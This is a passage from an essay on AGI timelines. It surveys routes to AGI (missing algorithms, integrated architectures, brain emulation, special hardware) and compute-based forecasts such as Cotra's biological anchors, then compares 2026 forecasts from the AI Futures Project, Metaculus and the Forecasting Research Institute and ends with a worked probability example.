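A LessWrong writer called lsusr went further in 2021, with five predictions in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*:

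1. Neural networks of the current kind will never beat people in every field (leaving robotics aside), however large they get.
2. The brain uses a radically different learning algorithm, which gains more from extra data.
3. That algorithm would fit in a handful of papers like the ones Einstein published in 1905.
4. Once the mathematics is public, computers will be running it at scale in less than 10 years.
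5. Within 10 years after that, a start-up will be able to afford a version that outstrips the smartest person alive.

An "overhang" here is surplus hardware that could be put to use once someone finds the right algorithm. Readers objected that the usual name is "hardware overhang", and lsusr accepted the correction. When asked how likely the predictions were to be right, lsusr answered "at least 10%". One reader gave the first three predictions probabilities of 95%, 60% and 75%, but put the fourth well below 5% and the fifth well below 1%.

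The reader's reason was that computers are too small. A computer has about as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but each neuron has thousands of synapses, while a transistor connects to perhaps ten others. However, this comparison ignores speed. A transistor can switch about a billion times a second, while most neurons fire at most a few times a second, so a computer can reuse one part to do the work of many.

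The first prediction still holds, mainly because it requires only one field in which people do better. The fourth and fifth allow up to 20 years between publication and superhuman performance, a much slower arrival than Byrnes fears.

### Many mechanisms working together

David Deutsch thought that AGI research might be missing just one idea. In a 2012 reply, Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "AGI" and leads the open-source project OpenCog, attributed the absence of AGI to weak hardware, small budgets and the difficulty of integrating components. He argued that no known algorithm produces general intelligence by itself, and that the brain combines many structures that evolved to fit together as closely as the body's organs do. Researchers may already have most of the parts but have combined them in the wrong way.

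Goertzel proposes combining methods so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. A program that reasons by logic soon faces more possible steps than it can try. A neural network can suggest promising steps, and the logic program can catch the suggestions that are wrong. AI systems that write proofs in Lean already work roughly like this, but they rely mostly on one large network, so their success doesn't show that AGI needs many parts.

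Adam Marblestone's guess that the brain may use 20 or 30 procedures also fits this route. Progress should be gradual, because no single discovery would be enough and every new part has to work with the old ones. It would also depend more on money and organisation than a search for one idea would.

This doesn't necessarily mean that AGI will arrive late. In 2024 Goertzel said that human-level AGI could plausibly arrive within three to eight years, between 2027 and 2032. As Loosemore's complaint about complex systems suggests, people may have to find the right combination by experiment, but experiments are much faster with software than with brains.

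### Copying a brain

Researchers could also skip the search for principles and copy a working brain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg set out the steps in a 2008 roadmap for whole-brain emulation. Engineers would scan a preserved brain in fine detail, use software to turn the images into a model of every neuron and connection, and run the model on a large computer connected to a real or simulated body.

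Scanning alone is a huge job. The 2024 map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex takes up 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole human brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so mapping it at the same resolution would take about 1.7 million petabytes. A mouse brain, at roughly 500 cubic millimetres, would take about 700 petabytes. Nobody has mapped a whole mammal brain in this detail.

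Interpreting the scan may be harder. Images of dead tissue show where the synapses are but not everything about how they behave, and the mixed results with fly and worm models suggest that the missing information matters more in some animals than in others. If the synapses in an emulation of a person never changed, it couldn't form new memories and would be a poor researcher. Its builders would therefore also need to know the brain's rules for changing synapses, although they wouldn't need to understand why those rules produce intelligence.

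The economist Robin Hanson has argued that emulations could come before any other kind of AGI, because copying a brain is easier than understanding it. His argument was more persuasive when AI progress was slow. Emulation alone would probably take decades to produce AGI, unless AI systems make the scanning and modelling much faster. In that case, those systems might well reach AGI first.

Neuroscience can help researchers build AGI without a complete copy of the brain. Reverse-engineering means studying the brain until its useful principles are clear and then building systems that use them, as Byrnes and George hope to do with the cortex. The date of AGI then depends on how many principles there are and whether researchers can separate them from the biology.

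### Other hardware, or no route

Colin Hales wants to reproduce the brain's physics instead of calculating it. He would build chips in which real currents produce electromagnetic fields like those around neurons. Existing "neuromorphic" chips wouldn't satisfy him. Intel's 2024 Hala Point system, for example, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, but they are digital.

Living cells would meet his demand more directly. In 2022 the Australian company Cortical Labs reported that about 800,000 neurons growing on a chip had got better at the video game Pong. Johannes Jaeger expects AGI, if it comes at all, to come from this sort of laboratory. Playing Pong is very far from general intelligence, and neither approach has a trend that anyone could use to predict a date for AGI.

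Hales's route to AGI is necessary only if digital machines can't do the intellectual work. Each task they master reduces the need for his route, whatever it might contribute to consciousness.

Landgrebe and Smith think no route to AGI exists, and van Rooij and colleagues rule out AGI for at least the next few decades. Penrose thinks AGI requires new physics and machines that use it. Their arguments all have serious gaps, but their views still deserve some weight, because AGI could fail to arrive for a reason none of them has identified.

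### Cannell's dividing questions

Jacob Cannell thinks a few questions about the brain explain why forecasters disagree so much. One is whether its algorithms for intelligence are simple or complex, and a related one is whether the mind is mostly learned software or mostly inherited hardware. Another is whether the brain runs its algorithms efficiently.

Someone who thinks the brain is complex and inefficient will see little to learn from it. Cannell attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI safety, and says it leads people to expect an alien kind of AGI, based on pure mathematics, that improves very suddenly. If the brain is complex but efficient, nobody could easily understand it or do much better, which leads to Hanson's emulations. Cannell himself thinks the brain is simple and efficient, so he expects AGI to resemble a brain and to need about as much computation.

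He doesn't name anybody who answers "simple" and "inefficient". That combination gives the most reason to worry about someone building AGI in a basement, because a short program might then run on a modest computer.

Cannell believes evidence can answer these questions, and he once offered a bet to prove it. A critic had asked why parrots beat cats at language when cats have larger brains, since size should matter if brains are general learning machines. Cannell bet that parrots have more neurons in the region that corresponds to the cortex, then cited research that found remarkably densely packed neurons there. The largest parrots have as many as some monkeys, and more than the 300 million or so in a cat's cortex. The critic was impressed, but pointed out that parrots also seem to outdo chimpanzees, which have about six billion. Cannell suggested that parrots spend longer learning. That may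 be true, but an explanation based on either neurons or learning time is harder to refute than the claim he originally bet on.

His question about efficiency is less useful for predicting when AGI will arrive. The brain runs on about 20 watts. Even if no machine could do the same work on less, a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as five million brains. Developers can therefore use systems less efficient than the brain for a long time before they have to match it.

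### Complexity does not mean late, and simplicity does not mean soon

The complexity of the cortex implies that AGI is far off only if AGI must copy the cortex, a premise that many critics of the algorithm mindset skip. If AGI can be built another way, the cortex's complexity delays only the people trying to copy or reverse-engineer it, and AGI arrives by whichever route succeeds first.

A critic can repair the argument by claiming that general intelligence needs this much complexity in any form. That is plausible, but trained networks are also very complex, so the critic would still have to show that learning can't produce the right kind of complexity in a reasonable time, which the number of cell types in the cortex doesn't establish.

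The opposite inference, from "the algorithm is short" to "AGI is close", fails too. Multiplication is a good example. To multiply 12 by 34, the usual method needs four small multiplications, one for each pair of digits. In 1960 a 23-year-old student in Moscow, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a way to do it with three:

- 1 × 3 = 3
- 2 × 4 = 8
- (1 + 2) × (3 + 4) = 21, and 21 − 3 − 8 = 10

The answer is 3 hundreds, 10 tens and 8 ones, or 408. Repeating the trick saves a lot of work for numbers with thousands of digits. The method is short enough to fit on a postcard, but people multiplied for thousands of years without finding it. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had conjectured that no such shortcut existed, and Karatsuba found one within a week of hearing him say so.

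A short algorithm can therefore arrive both very late and very suddenly. Suppose researchers have the same chance *p* of finding the brain's learning rule in any given year. Then

chance of finding it within *n* years = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, they have an even chance of success within about 34 years. If it is 5%, they need about 13.5 years. The length of the program doesn't appear in the formula. Nobody knows *p*, but decades of failure are some evidence that it is small.

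But *p* can change. If AI systems let researchers try ten times as many equally good ideas each year, a 2% annual chance of discovery would rise to about 18%, and the cumulative chance would reach 50% after three and a half years. The routes are therefore hard to separate, because scaling might bring forward the discovery that leads to AGI even if it never produces AGI directly.

### Forecasts based on computing power

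Nobody can predict when an insight will come, so some forecasters have tried to predict when AGI will arrive from something easier to measure. They estimate how much computation the brain uses and then when people will be able to afford that much.

Joseph Carlsmith used his interviews with neuroscientists to make such an estimate in 2020. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations per second are enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less than a 10% chance that it takes more than 10²¹. He added that this assumes the right software, which might be very hard to create. His estimate is for running that software, so it doesn't show how long people will need to find it.

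Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of his at Open Philanthropy, tried to fill that gap the same year with her "biological anchors" method for forecasting "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Each anchor uses a biological fact to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system. The smallest estimate comes from a human lifetime. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations while it grows up. The largest estimate counts the computation done by every nervous system since the first ones evolved, which she put at about 10⁴¹ operations.

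She gave the most weight to the anchors in between, which were based on the computation needed to train neural networks. She projected how fast computers would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve, and how much developers would spend. From these she estimated when developers could afford the computation for each anchor, which gave a range of forecasts centred on the early 2050s.

The spread was wide because the largest anchor is 10¹⁷ times the smallest, which is more than 56 doublings. If the useful computation developers can buy doubled every year, they would reach the largest anchor about 56 years after the smallest.

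Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in 2021. He pointed out that a brain also uses 20 watts, and that nobody would predict AGI for the year engineers learned to supply a computer with 20 watts. The computation a task needs depends on the algorithm, and there is no reason for a machine's algorithm to use resources as the brain does. He also noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had tried the same approach in 1988, when he put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second and expected supercomputers to match human intelligence by about 2010.

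In early 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reassessed Cotra's report (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2026). He credits her with foreseeing the success of scaling and the AI boom, and thinks her assumptions mostly did better than her critics'. But he no longer finds her date plausible. He says current opinion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra herself had moved her estimate to 2040 by 2022.

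Alexander mostly blames Cotra's estimate of how fast algorithms improve. She had only one real study to go on, which covered image recognition, and she chose a slower rate than it found. She assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. At one halving every two and a half years, algorithms become four times as efficient in five years, compared with 172 times at the 2.8-fold yearly gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* reported. Some of Alexander's readers suspected that social pressure to give a respectable date also played a part. He looked into this and came to doubt it, since she had so little freedom in choosing her estimate.

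His diagnosis partly vindicates Yudkowsky, because the forecast went wrong on how good the algorithms would be, which a count of the brain's operations leaves out. But computing power turned out to be a much better guide than Yudkowsky allowed, and a forecaster who ignored it would have missed the main reason for the past decade's progress.

The anchors were less accurate. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 20 times the lifetime anchor, but GPT-4 was not AGI.

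### Current forecasts

Forecasters now disagree by more than 20 years, partly because they are predicting different things. The AI Futures Project, best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, uses several milestones. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that the company would prefer to the world's best human researchers working without AI. The only one of these milestones that is clearly AGI is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which beats top experts at virtually everything and could automate all white-collar work.

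In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. They give a 35% to 65% chance that the Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much, although the group is urging companies and governments to do so.

Their main reason is the METR report. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for about 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the rate about 1.7-fold. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated this and other trends. Most of their simple methods put the researcher milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. They warn that they wrote quickly and may have made errors.

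The group's dates have moved considerably. In December 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of the acceleration that METR's figures now imply at less than 4%.

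Small changes in the inputs can shift the forecast by about a year. Until the summer the group relied on METR's "time horizons", which measure the length of tasks AI can complete with a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. Suppose the horizon is 10 hours and full automation needs 2,000 hours, about a working year, which is between seven and eight doublings. If the horizon doubles every five and a half months, as Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed, this takes about three and a half years. If it doubles every four months, the figure Kokotajlo adopted in April, it takes about two and a half.

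Nobody knows whether 2,000 hours is the right target either. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that full automation may not correspond to any finite horizon, and turned to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but thinks some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028.

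The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and people with good forecasting records, got a far later median date, 2050, from its expert panel in April and May, before the METR report. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the institute defines AGI as an AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

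The 2050 date assumes that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The institute reported in June that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. Together, the two answers imply only about a 40% chance that it will happen by 2050.

On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, the July forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker system has to pass a Turing test, answer school-level mathematics questions, interpret ambiguous Winograd-style sentences and learn an old video game. The stronger one has to pass a longer and harder Turing test and assemble a complicated model car, so a machine that could do every office job would still fail if it couldn't build the car.

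| Forecast | What has to arrive | Date or chance | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 | All tests passed by one system |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system", including robotics | October 2032 | All tests passed by one system |
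| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI better than top professionals in most non-physical work, at limited cost | Median 2050 | Panel agrees that AGI exists before 2100 |

Some forecasts don't define AGI. As Lee points out, the last of the nine predictions in this year's *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, is simply "AGI 2027". Without a definition, nobody will be able to judge fairly whether it came true.

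Recent experience favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the past 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18. This is a good reason to discount a forecast that implied much slower progress by now. It is weaker evidence about AGI itself, because a trend can hold for years and still end before AGI is reached.

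### A worked illustration

The numbers below are invented, and only the method matters. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that scaling is the route that works, 30% that AGI needs a missing algorithm, and 20% that it needs a copied brain or special hardware, or is impossible. If scaling is the right route, they give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2035. With a missing algorithm the chance is 30%, and in the remaining case it is zero. The total is

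0.5 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 0% = 49%

Now suppose they come to doubt scaling and move 20 points of weight from the first route to the second:

0.3 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% + 0.2 × 0% = 39%

They would get the same 39% if they kept the original weights but lowered the chance that scaling succeeds by 2035 from 80% to 60%. Two people can therefore agree on a date even if their assumptions are very different.

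News about the cortex has a smaller effect. If new wiring maps showed that every area learns by its own rule, this person might move 10 points from the missing algorithm to the third group. Their forecast would fall only from 49% to 46%, because half their weight is on a route that doesn't depend on how the cortex works. For someone who gave scaling no chance and put 80% on the missing algorithm, the same discovery might shift 40 points and halve the forecast, from 24% to 12%.
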